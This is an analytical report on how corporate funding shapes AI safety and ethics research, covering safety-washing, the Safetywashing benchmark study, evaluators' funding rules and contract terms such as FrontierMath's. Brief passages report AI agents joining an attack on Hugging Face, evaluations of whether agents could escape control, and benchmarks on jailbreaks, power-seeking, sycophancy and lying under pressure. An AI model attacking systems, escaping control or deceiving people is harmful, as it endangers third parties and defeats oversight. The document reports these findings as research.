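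The change was not permanent. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, an area that Luke Muehlhauser had described as partly closed to Open Philanthropy. By then other funders had become more important. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* described Open Philanthropy's new work with donors other than Good Ventures as a major change of direction, with "a surprising degree of early success". Longview Philanthropy now pays for research on AI consciousness in Toronto, so work on digital minds has continued despite its main potential donor's lack of interest.

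Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund two of his projects meant to bring in more donors, and had discouraged him from working on them. One reader doubted that funding the projects would have diversified funding much, since another rich donor already backed them. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged Habryka, and agreed that the field needed more funders. When the 2024 announcement came out, Open Philanthropy called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

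### Telling steering from growth

Funding can steer a field by drawing researchers from one subject to another, or enlarge it by supporting research that would not otherwise have existed while other subjects carry on as before. A grant that leads a philosopher to write about AI instead of promises steers the field, whereas one that creates a job for someone who would otherwise have left philosophy enlarges it without taking researchers from other subjects.

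The worked example includes both added research and displacement. In the first year of the grants, the laboratories using the 80% method still write their ten papers, so the company has only added research. In the next generation they write five, because newcomers have gone where more papers are being published. Someone who checked after one year would find only growth and might look no further. The method's share of papers falls in both cases, so researchers have to count the papers on each subject over several years to tell the two apart.

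The distinction also depends on what a grant pays for. A tenured professor who writes more about AI will usually write less about something else, unless the grant reduces her teaching. A new postdoc adds research time to the department, but might otherwise have had another job in philosophy. The university might also later offer a permanent post in AI ethics instead of one in ancient philosophy because it already has a group working on AI. The two posts in the new group at the LSE will last four years, so any effect on permanent hiring there would appear only after they end.

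Grant competitions offer a good way to separate steering from growth, because some applicants wanted the money and narrowly failed to get it. Researchers could follow every team that the Alignment Project shortlisted, funded or not, for five years and compare what they publish. If the unsuccessful teams worked on alignment anyway, the money made little difference to their subject. If they went back to economics or cryptography, it did, and the next step would be to see what the winners gave up. Winners who published as much as before on their old subjects, while new staff did the alignment work, would be evidence of growth. The comparison would be rough, because the judges presumably chose the stronger teams, but much fairer than comparing winners with academics who never applied.

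Withdrawals can also show whether funding affects which questions are studied. The researchers who lost Good Ventures' money in 2024 either kept to their subjects, moved to subjects that still had a funder, or left research. Their publications up to about 2028 would show which was most common. Rethink Priorities' account suggests that outcomes will differ even within one organisation, depending on whether another donor stepped in.

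In philosophy and law, where grants are fewer, job advertisements might be more useful evidence than papers. Someone could count the posts advertised each year by subject and funder. If posts in the philosophy of AI and total posts rose by the same number, funders would have added jobs. If the total stayed flat or fell while ethics or the history of philosophy lost posts, it would be more likely that funding had steered hiring, although growing student demand for AI could produce the same pattern without philanthropy.

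Job advertisements and most grants and publications are already public. The names of unsuccessful applicants usually are not, so a study of shortlisted teams would need the funders' cooperation. Researchers would also have to ask academics directly about proposals they never submitted because they guessed that a funder would not like them.

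## Whether accepting the money makes companies look safer than they are

A company can benefit from funding an academic even if she never changes a finding or a research question, because her name may reassure the public. Abdalla and Abdalla found that tobacco companies gave grants partly to look responsible. Critics call the AI version safety-washing, which means using work labelled as safety research to make a company or product look safer than it is.

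### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

"Safety-washing" is a recent variant of "ethics-washing". Critics modelled that term on "greenwashing", which means advertising a concern for the environment without acting on it. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* dates "ethics-washing" in AI to 2019, when critics turned against the ethical principles that companies and governments had been publishing. A study from that year counted 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016.

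In *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) collected 15 academic papers that define ethics-washing. In all of the definitions, an organisation signals a commitment to ethics but its intentions or behaviour fall short. Biddle and his colleagues prefer to judge only behaviour, because outsiders cannot observe intentions. On their definition, a company that behaves badly without advertising its ethics is not ethics-washing.

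Applied to funded academics, the charge is that the company's reputation benefits from them but their work does not make its products less dangerous. Either part can be true without the other. A team that found a reliable way to stop chatbots from helping poisoners would reduce the danger and also make its sponsor look good. A team whose method did not work might publish it in a journal that nobody outside the field reads, so its sponsor's reputation would not benefit.

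A company can also fund excellent research and ignore it. Mich Ciurria's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2026) quotes a definition of ethics-washing by the philosopher Lisa Herzog and her colleagues, in which the researchers' conclusions do not significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology. An academic cannot prevent this by doing better research, because the company decides whether to act on it.

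### "Ethical AI" at MIT

In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate student in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, run by the lab's director, Joichi Ito, and left in August 2019 when Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

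On this account, the companies could accept voluntary principles and even laws that required technical adjustments, such as testing facial recognition for racial bias, but they opposed bans. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for a milder law in Washington state that relied on such tests. A computer scientist who made facial recognition fairer would have helped Microsoft's case, whatever she thought of the bans.

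Ochigame reports that the companies' announcements about ethics frequently cited research supported by a $27 million fund that the Media Lab ran with a Harvard centre. Most of the money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, and the Knight Foundation also contributed. A scholar who would never have taken a grant from Microsoft could therefore have taken one from the fund and added to the company's credibility.

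Ochigame also describes a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, the body that Google, Microsoft and others had founded. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about a California bill that expanded the use of software to decide which defendants to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software altogether, but the draft statement treated the software's bias as a technical problem. One of them warned that the participation of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". They urged Ito to leave the partnership. Ito privately told a billionaire that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed.

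The academics got a sentence added to the final statement saying that many experts think nobody should be jailed on a score alone, without a hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession that did the companies little harm, since none of the major ones sold the scoring software. The companies continued to list MIT as a member.

Ochigame's account is first-hand and quotes emails, which makes it better evidence than most complaints about ethics-washing. Its broadest claim, that most well-funded work on ethical AI suits the industry's lobbying, is less well supported. Ochigame gives no count and concedes that some of the research is useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Money meant to buy respectability can also pay for a place where critics organise. The fund helped create the FAccT conference, for example, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored and which later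 turned down Google's money.

### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook endows AI ethics institute at German university TUM* (2019) notes that the company had faced two years of criticism, including for failing to stop fake news. TUM said that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second in command, confirmed the gift at a conference in Munich.

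The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, defended the terms in Times Higher Education's *Facebook funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said that a written agreement left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts, not permanent professorships. Lütge thought this reduced the pressure to win another grant, and so to avoid antagonising Facebook.

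That is true for the university, which would have no professors to keep paying when the money ran out, but less true for the postdocs, who would lose their jobs. Facebook had also called the grant "initial", so everyone at the institute knew there might be more money.

Other European researchers were cautious but did not condemn the arrangement. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, said universities should be "very aware" of ethics-washing, which she described as companies claiming to act ethically to stave off regulation. She said she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought industry could legitimately fund ethics research, but not as "a kind of 'absolution'" for its own responsibilities.

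Lütge accepted that Facebook might gain reputation and saw nothing wrong with that, provided the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people. This is the strongest defence available to a funded academic, because it concedes that the company may benefit but denies that this is wrong. He added the condition that Facebook must act on the findings, not just fund the research.

The institute has since studied, among other things, how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and other road users. This work is useful, but Facebook does not make cars, so it cannot act on the findings. The institute would meet Lütge's condition if it could name a change Facebook made to its own products because of the research.

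### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reports that the council would have had eight members and met four times that year.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Segal (2019) reports that 2,476 Google employees signed a petition to remove her. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, they objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

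Biddle and colleagues think the council's structure was a problem whoever its members were. The members were unpaid, and Google's engineers were free to ignore their advice. Drawing on organisation theory, Biddle and colleagues say that a unit has power inside an organisation if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is central to what other units do. Closing such a unit would cause serious disruption, but Google closed its council with no visible delay to any products.

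A company-funded university institute would nearly always fail this test too. If the institute Facebook funded in Munich had closed, Facebook's engineers would have gone on working as before. A company therefore misleads people if it presents such a grant as a check on its own behaviour. Failing the test does not make the grant itself ethics-washing, because most universities never promise to police their donors.

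Hiring respected people can also backfire. Google's council was supposed to show that the company took its principles seriously, but a journalist at MIT Technology Review called it "the most acute example" of ethics-washing in AI.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

These cases provide little evidence on whether funded safety work reduces risk. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), several of them from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, looked for such evidence in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, uses that term for presenting an advance in general capability (knowledge and reasoning) as an advance in safety. If larger models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and announce that it has made AI safer.

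They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then applied principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation among the models, so they used it as a single capability score.

Next they ranked the models by capability, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks, Spearman's correlation, when there are no ties, is

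ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main US college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low.

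| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, as a stand-in for supervising AI systems that know more than people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
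| Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tested tracked capability closely. Most of these correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing used to train the model as they did with capability. The negative figures mean more capable models did worse. A company cannot improve those scores by training a larger model, and the last row suggests that larger models become more dangerous in at least one respect.

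A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The way researchers measure calibration can greatly affect how closely the scores track accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, mixes calibration with accuracy, and across chat models it correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

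Ren and colleagues also give an example of a company using a benchmark misleadingly. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. For comparison, its makers also included questions that do contain the answer. Scores on these easier questions correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

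Research can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that gives accurate medical advice will hurt fewer people, even if it became accurate only by growing larger. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink without help from safety researchers, so those researchers should work on problems that will not. They also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

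Their evidence is dated, because the strongest models in the sample are from 2024 and far weaker than today's. What some benchmarks measure may also have changed as models improved. They think one older test of deliberately tricky questions once measured something distinct from capability but no longer does. The correlations also don't justify their conclusion that alignment theory, the abstract study of how advanced AI might go wrong, is a "counterproductive" guide for research, because tests on 26 existing models cannot refute a prediction about systems that nobody has built.

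Several of the same researchers later tried to build a better test of honesty. Their MASK benchmark, released in 2025, compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This agrees with the earlier result for sycophancy, though the teams overlap.

### Choosing a project

Ren and colleagues blame safety-washing partly on companies' public relations, but academics contribute too. Research by a well-known safety team tends to count as safety research whatever it contains, and some applicants mislead philanthropists who want to fund safety, describing ordinary AI research as safety research to suit them.

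A computer scientist offered money by an AI company can ask whether the next, larger model would solve the problem anyway. If so, she may spend two years raising a score that would have risen without her, and the company can present the rise as progress on safety. She can guard against this by testing her method on models of several sizes, comparing each with the same model without the method, and publishing how closely the safety score tracks general capability. A project on flattery or on getting round safeguards is less likely to give the company a score that improves simply because its models get larger.

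Philosophers and lawyers have no benchmark to check, so the closest test is to ask what the company would do differently if the research went against it. Legal research that might change a company's terms of service could reduce risk, but a commentary on principles the company has already adopted probably could not.

### The philosophers whom companies hire

In 2026 critics applied the ethics-washing charge to philosophers. In March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) named four philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character" and said he would keep teaching at New York University. Some of these employees keep a university role, and the companies benefit from their standing much as they would from a grantee's.

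The Chilean philosopher Camilo Pino told the Argentine outlet El Destape, for *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA*, that AI companies hire most of their philosophers for ethics-washing. He said the philosophers' tasks are technical, such as getting chatbots to recognise what they don't know instead of inventing facts. This weakens his charge, because a company that uses philosophers to reduce false answers benefits from their work as well as their reputation. His underlying objection may be that philosophers should be criticising the industry from outside.

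H. Mustafa Akyol makes that complaint more clearly. In an essay summarised in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), he argues that institutions turn thinkers into "hinkers", who apply an existing framework and no longer ask whether it is legitimate. On this view, a philosopher at an AI company could work conscientiously to make its chatbot better behaved without being able to ask whether the company should build it at all.

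Ciurria is much harsher, calling it "naïve, and in fact ridiculous" to think that technology capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics. She says that companies fire ethicists who point out major risks, but her evidence is Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell in 2020 and 2021. The Week relays a subtler suspicion, that hiring philosophers signals to the public that the models are advanced enough to deserve the attention of "serious people". A company could gain from that impression even if it made the models seem more dangerous.

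The participants mostly describe their work without answering the charge. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does "light consultancy" for AI firms, wrote under the Daily Nous list that he gives a program a moral dilemma, questions it about the weak points in its argument, and reports on its reasoning. No company has advertised this work, so it can hardly be improving their reputations. It is also not obviously safety work, since more rigorous reasoning is close to what Ren and colleagues would call general capability.

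The philosopher Geoff Keeling has run workshops on "moral imagination" at DeepMind to help engineers think through the ethical implications of their products, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI może mieć moralność*, a Polish report on a New York Times article. The workshops could change a product, but only if the engineers have time to act on them. David Chalmers, who studies consciousness at New York University, said in the same report that demand for philosophers trained in AI now probably exceeds supply, and that he encourages students to enter the field.

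Another commenter on the list, who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics, found that most jobs at AI companies required programming skills. Those skills would not matter if companies wanted ethicists only for show. But a former employee wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he left in 2026 over the weak restrictions in one of Google's contracts. He describes institutions failing "one after another" to keep their promises about AI ethics under pressure, though he admits that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations. Still, Biddle and colleagues' definition compares what a company advertises with what it does, so by that definition the contracts matter more than the hiring.

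### What would show that reputations are being laundered

To show that a company is laundering its reputation by funding academics, critics would need evidence that it uses the academics' work or names in public, that people trust it more as a result, and that it doesn't deserve the extra trust.

There is some evidence of the first. Besides the announcements that Ochigame describes, a Pentagon advisory board published principles for military AI in 2019. Eric Schmidt chaired the board, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It cited academics whom the MIT-Harvard fund had sponsored, as well as the companies' own ethics groups. *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021) reports that the Oracle-backed group whose criticism Google dismissed had claimed in 2017 that Google paid for hundreds of papers supporting its policy interests.

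Critics chose these examples, but a systematic count is possible. Many public consultations on AI publish the companies' submissions. A researcher could list the academic papers cited in them, look up who funded each one, and compare the results with the funding of papers on the same subject that the companies didn't cite. Without that comparison the count would mean little, because a company will cite a helpful paper whoever funded it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on an effective-altruist forum, predicts that AI companies will use alignment work to look safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules, which it calls "align-washing". The count would also test this prediction. If it is right, companies should cite their safety research most often when they are opposing a law.

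None of these accounts measures public trust, but a cheap experiment could. One group would read an announcement of a new AI model, a second would read the same announcement with a line about the company's funding of university safety research, and a third would also learn that the researchers had found a problem the company had not fixed. Everyone would then rate how safe they think the model is. If the second group rated it safer than the first did, and the third rated it no less safe than the second, the company would be getting credit for funding research whether or not it acted on the findings. Legislators' staff would be better subjects than the general public because they help write the rules.

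The hardest part is establishing whether the extra trust is undeserved, because that requires an independent measure of how safe the product is. A company can also benefit without looking safe. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, told The Register in 2021 that technology companies, like tobacco companies, had used uncertainty as a weapon. He said many academics answer questions about the harm done by platforms such as YouTube with "who knows?", and use the doubt to justify more funding and more study. He believes this has deflected a lot of lawmaking. If he is right, an honest paper that ends by calling for further research could help its sponsor more than one that praises the product.

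The disclosure that O'Connor and Callender want from philosophers would make the citations much easier to count. It would do little about the effect of funding on companies' reputations, and might help a company that wants to be seen paying for serious scholarship, since its name would appear beside a respected academic's in every declaration.

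## Which rules and safeguards have been tried, and how well they work

Universities, journals and research organisations have tried several ways to protect research from funders' influence. The strictest is to refuse the money, and the mildest is to tell readers who paid. Between these, institutions review each offer, let an independent party distribute the funds, or negotiate better contracts. Most of the evidence on these measures concerns whether the money stopped or whether readers reacted to a disclosure, and hardly anyone has checked whether the research became more reliable.

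### Refusing the money

British universities agreed a protocol with the charity Cancer Research UK in 2004 to cut their ties with tobacco companies, according to *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026). Queen's University Belfast, for example, promises that it "will not knowingly accept funds from the tobacco industry". An anti-tobacco organisation used Google searches to identify 23 universities with public rules on tobacco funding, according to its conference abstract, *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025). Of these, 18 banned the funding outright and the others allowed exceptions for some disciplines. Because the organisation relied on Google searches, its figures cannot show how common bans are, and it did not measure their effects.

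The word "knowingly" in Belfast's promise matters because tobacco companies also give through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. The University of California's *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry* warns campuses about this and lists such firms for them. Refusing Anthropic's money would be harder for a university, since the company's employees can give their own money through a fund that pools many people's donations.

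The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, accepts no corporate donations, including from the technology companies it studies. Foundations fund it, generally without tying the money to particular projects. It can do without corporate money partly because policy research needs little computing power and no company's permission.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and donations that frontier AI companies' employees make or direct. The rule on employees' donations blocks the most obvious route by which Anthropic's new wealth could reach the company's outside evaluators. METR also charges nothing for its risk assessments. But it accepts a significant amount of free use of the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. It also takes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn,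 is an investor in Anthropic. METR's rule does not exclude him because he is not an employee.

METR still depends on the companies' permission. For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review evidence about whether their AI agents could escape control. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but non-public evidence could appear in it only with their approval, so readers cannot tell what a company kept back. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts the identity of an unreleased model's developer to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by a codename. This prevents leaks, but it also means few colleagues would notice if a company put pressure on the team.

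METR, which depends on OpenAI for access, has published findings that embarrassed the company. In August 2026 it reported that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI published its own account the same day, so the case does not show what would happen if METR wanted to publish something OpenAI preferred to keep quiet.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, thinks companies should pay for evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges the companies it works for a fair market price, as evaluators do in older industries. Its pay cannot depend on what it finds, it accepts no other grants or investments from companies whose models it tests, and staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation. Apollo would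 therefore presumably be wary of a large gift of computing, which METR accepts, while METR would turn down the fees that Apollo charges.

An evaluator that works for free can still lose its access to a company's models. Losing a paying customer probably does more damage, because the evaluator loses money for salaries as well as a subject to study. But the best way to find out would be to compare paid and unpaid evaluators' conclusions about the same models, and nobody seems to have done so.

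### California's review of tobacco grants

In the early 2000s, several academic units at the University of California began to refuse tobacco money. The university's president, Bob Dynes, objected, and after a long argument about academic freedom, the faculty's assembly sided with him in 2005. Its resolution, quoted in the University of California's *Tobacco*, left individual academics free to accept or refuse money from any source according to their conscience, but did not let a department refuse to process a colleague's grant because of where it came from.

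In 2007 the University of California's governing board, the Regents, rejected a ban on research funding from the tobacco industry. Some Regents feared that a ban would limit academic freedom and lead to bans on other industries with disputed effects on health, according to California Healthline's *UC Regents Reject Ban on Tobacco-Funded Research*. The Regents required a special review instead. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the university's San Francisco campus and a prominent critic of the industry, writes in *The entire 10 campus University of California is free of tobacco industry research money* (2013) that the compromise also forbade departments from adopting blanket bans.

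The University of California's *Regent Policy 2309* (2007) requires at least three academics with relevant expertise to review a proposed study before anyone can apply to a tobacco company for funding. They judge whether the study uses sound methods and could reach objective conclusions, then write a report with a recommendation. The chancellor, who heads the campus, makes a decision and gives reasons in writing, and the university posts both documents on its website.

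| Date | Tobacco companies' research money at the University of California |
|---|---|
| Mid-2007, before the rule | 23 active grants worth $16 million, all from Philip Morris USA |
| June 2011 | Two active grants worth $2.9 million, both older than the rule |
| August 2013 | None |
| October 2023 | Berkeley's chancellor approves two projects with Philip Morris money |
| April 2025 | Berkeley's chancellor approves another |

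No campus reported a new proposal up to June 2011, according to the University of California (2011), so for its first few years the review worked almost like a ban, without any committee having to reject an application. The prospect of defending an application publicly before colleagues may have deterred researchers. But Philip Morris may also have been offering less money, and nobody has compared California with similar universities that had no review.

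Tobacco money returned to UC Berkeley in 2023. The *Chancellor's Determination and Rationale for Approval of Research Funded by Philip Morris* (2023) and a UC Berkeley letter of April 2025 both concern the Berkeley Sensor and Actuator Center, which companies can support through an industry affiliates programme. The Regents stopped requiring an annual report on tobacco money in 2014, so anyone who wants to track it now has to read the decisions one at a time.

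The review also covers only methods. In 2006 Philip Morris gave UCLA $6 million, its largest grant at the university, for research on teenage smoking that included brain scans of smokers aged 14 to 21. The company said it wanted to increase scientific understanding of how teenagers become addicted and how they quit. A committee might well have found the methods excellent, and the policy would have given it no reason to ask why a cigarette company preferred to fund brain scans over, say, a study of its own advertising. Reviewers of AI companies' grants would need to ask that kind of question too.

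### General policies and the fossil fuel industry

Most universities have rules on conflicts of interest that apply to every funder. Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens collected 39 policies on research funding and integrity from 32 leading universities, the 24 in Britain's Russell Group and the eight in America's Ivy League. They compared these with 50 news articles and opinion pieces about fossil fuel companies' funding of universities. The articles mentioned the industry or its companies 120 times, but only three of the policies named it.

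The policies that named the fossil fuel industry varied. The London School of Economics treats coal mining for power stations and extraction from tar sands as high-risk. Oxford accepts fossil fuel money for research that is unrelated to extraction or meant to speed the transition to net-zero carbon emissions. This resembles Abdalla and Abdalla's proposal to allow technology companies' money for some subjects and not for others. A committee applying Oxford's rule would still have to decide whether research on capturing carbon from power stations speeds the transition or prolongs the use of gas.

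Universities elsewhere have restricted funding by company instead of by subject. Princeton announced in 2022 that it would refuse money from 90 companies in coal and tar sands. BP was not one of them, and it was still sponsoring Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative when Common Dreams reported on the industry's ties to universities in 2024. BP gave the initiative over $2 million between 2012 and 2017. In 2017 a public relations firm working with BP wrote in an internal memo that the partnership was a way of "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". Critics of AI companies have no document this direct about why a company funds a university.

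VU Amsterdam refuses research partnerships with fossil fuel companies that cannot show a commitment to the goals of the Paris climate agreement. A rule based on conduct gives companies a reason to change, and it suits academics like Luke Stark, who objected to Google's conduct. For AI, a university might accept money only from companies that let outside researchers test their models. But someone at the university then has to judge whether a company has kept its word.

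Ceccon and colleagues conclude that general rules on transparency are not enough and that many leave too much to researchers' discretion. They favour tighter restrictions on the industry. However, one researcher coded all the documents without a second person checking the results, and the study covered only the wording of the policies. A university with a vague policy but a determined ethics committee might turn down more money than one whose policy names an industry but is never enforced. Someone could repeat the study for AI companies in a few weeks, ideally also counting the offers that universities had declined.

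### Letting somebody else choose

A company can give money to an intermediary, which then chooses the projects. The researcher never negotiates with the company, and if the company has no say in who gets the grants, she need not fear losing her next one over a disappointing result.

The UK AI Security Institute decides who receives grants from its Alignment Project, and OpenAI supplied only part of the money. But a member of OpenAI's board was among the fund's advisers at its launch, and an adviser can influence a fund's stated priorities without scoring applications.

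Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. That year it announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, administered the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included people from AI companies. After Meridian closed in 2025, the forum took over the fund, so researchers would now be applying to an organisation that the companies set up and pay for.

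An applicant therefore can't learn much from an intermediary's name. The Council for Tobacco Research was also an intermediary and had scientific advisers, but the tobacco companies' lawyers picked some of its projects. Even when an intermediary chooses projects independently, the grant agreement determines who sees the results first, and it could promise its donors early access as easily as a company could write that right into its own contract.

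The best evidence that separation can work comes from research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston in 1980, and each has traditionally supplied about half of its core funding. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, partly because the researchers had not released their data. The institute asked an independent team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings. The reanalysis helped to justify stricter pollution limits, which car makers had good reason to oppose.

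The institute had two kinds of sponsor with opposed interests, so neither could expect results written to suit it. Many car companies also shared the industry's half of the funding. The Alignment Project has some of the same protection because a government contributes too. The AI Safety Fund has less, because the companies and philanthropists who support it broadly agree on which dangers matter most. Neither arrangement changes the subject that the companies chose to pay for. An economist who wants to study how AI affects wages cannot get money from the Alignment Project, however fairly it judges her proposal.

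### What a contract can take away

A funder can use a research contract to delay publication, as happened to Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. In the 1980s she agreed to compare Synthroid, a thyroid drug, with cheaper rivals in a study funded by Synthroid's maker. She found that the drugs were equivalent, but her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the company refused. In 1995 she withdrew her paper shortly before the medical journal *JAMA* was due to publish it, because the university would not defend her if the company sued. *JAMA* published it in 1997, and in the meantime patients had kept paying more than they needed to.

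Most universities now refuse contracts with such a clause. But other terms can do damage without restricting publication, as happened with a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, paid mathematicians to write hundreds of very hard, unpublished problems, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training. It announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch revised its paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

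Many contributors learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Some might have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known which company would benefit from their work.

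OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, to check the result independently. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably given the earlier model much more computing power. But people who doubted the 25% had no way to check it. A written agreement and a finished set of hidden problems would have spared both organisations much of the suspicion.

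Three terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI were at issue. The confidentiality clause kept the contributors from making an informed choice. OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned, so it controlled who could see and reuse them. The limit on training was not written down, so it depended on trust. None of these terms would have stopped Epoch from publishing a paper, so an academic who negotiated only for the freedom to publish would not have addressed any of them.

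Epoch AI now publishes its criteria for working with companies in *Our funding*. It asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. The page lists three contracts with OpenAI for work on FrontierMath, including a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind also paid Epoch in 2026 to test a DeepMind system on FrontierMath, so at least one of OpenAI's rivals now uses a benchmark that OpenAI helped to create.

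Epoch AI is unusually open about its funding. It gives amounts for most of its larger donations, which add up to about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of that, or roughly 96%, though Epoch does not point this out. Epoch also says that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But it does not say how much companies paid for each contract, so nobody outside can work out whether OpenAI's fees were a small or large part of Epoch's income.

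Epoch's openness is rare. The review that Common Dreams described found only 14 peer-reviewed papers and 21 reports by campaign groups on fossil fuel companies' ties to universities between 2003 and 2023, and it reported a widespread lack of information about amounts and contract terms. Without the contracts, outsiders can identify which universities take a company's money but can't tell what those universities promised in return.

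### What disclosure rules ask for

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but rules vary in what they require authors to reveal. The American Economic Association, which publishes several of the leading economics journals, tightened its rules in 2012 after critics accused economists of writing about finance without disclosing that banks had paid them. Authors in its journals must name any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in the past three years. They must also say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. Few other rules require this, although sponsored research agreements often give companies such a right, and knowing about it is more informative than knowing the funder's name.

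Since 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has required authors to report their funding and competing interests, including relevant money from the three years before submission. These disclosures appear only in the final version of the paper, so referees do not see them. Competition lawyers have drawn up broader guidelines, which ProMarket discusses with members of the drafting committee. These also cover interviews and social media, and encourage the people they apply to to ask conference organisers for a round of disclosures before the talks begin. This broader coverage would help with AI, where a professor may influence a law more by speaking to a journalist or a legislator than by writing an article.

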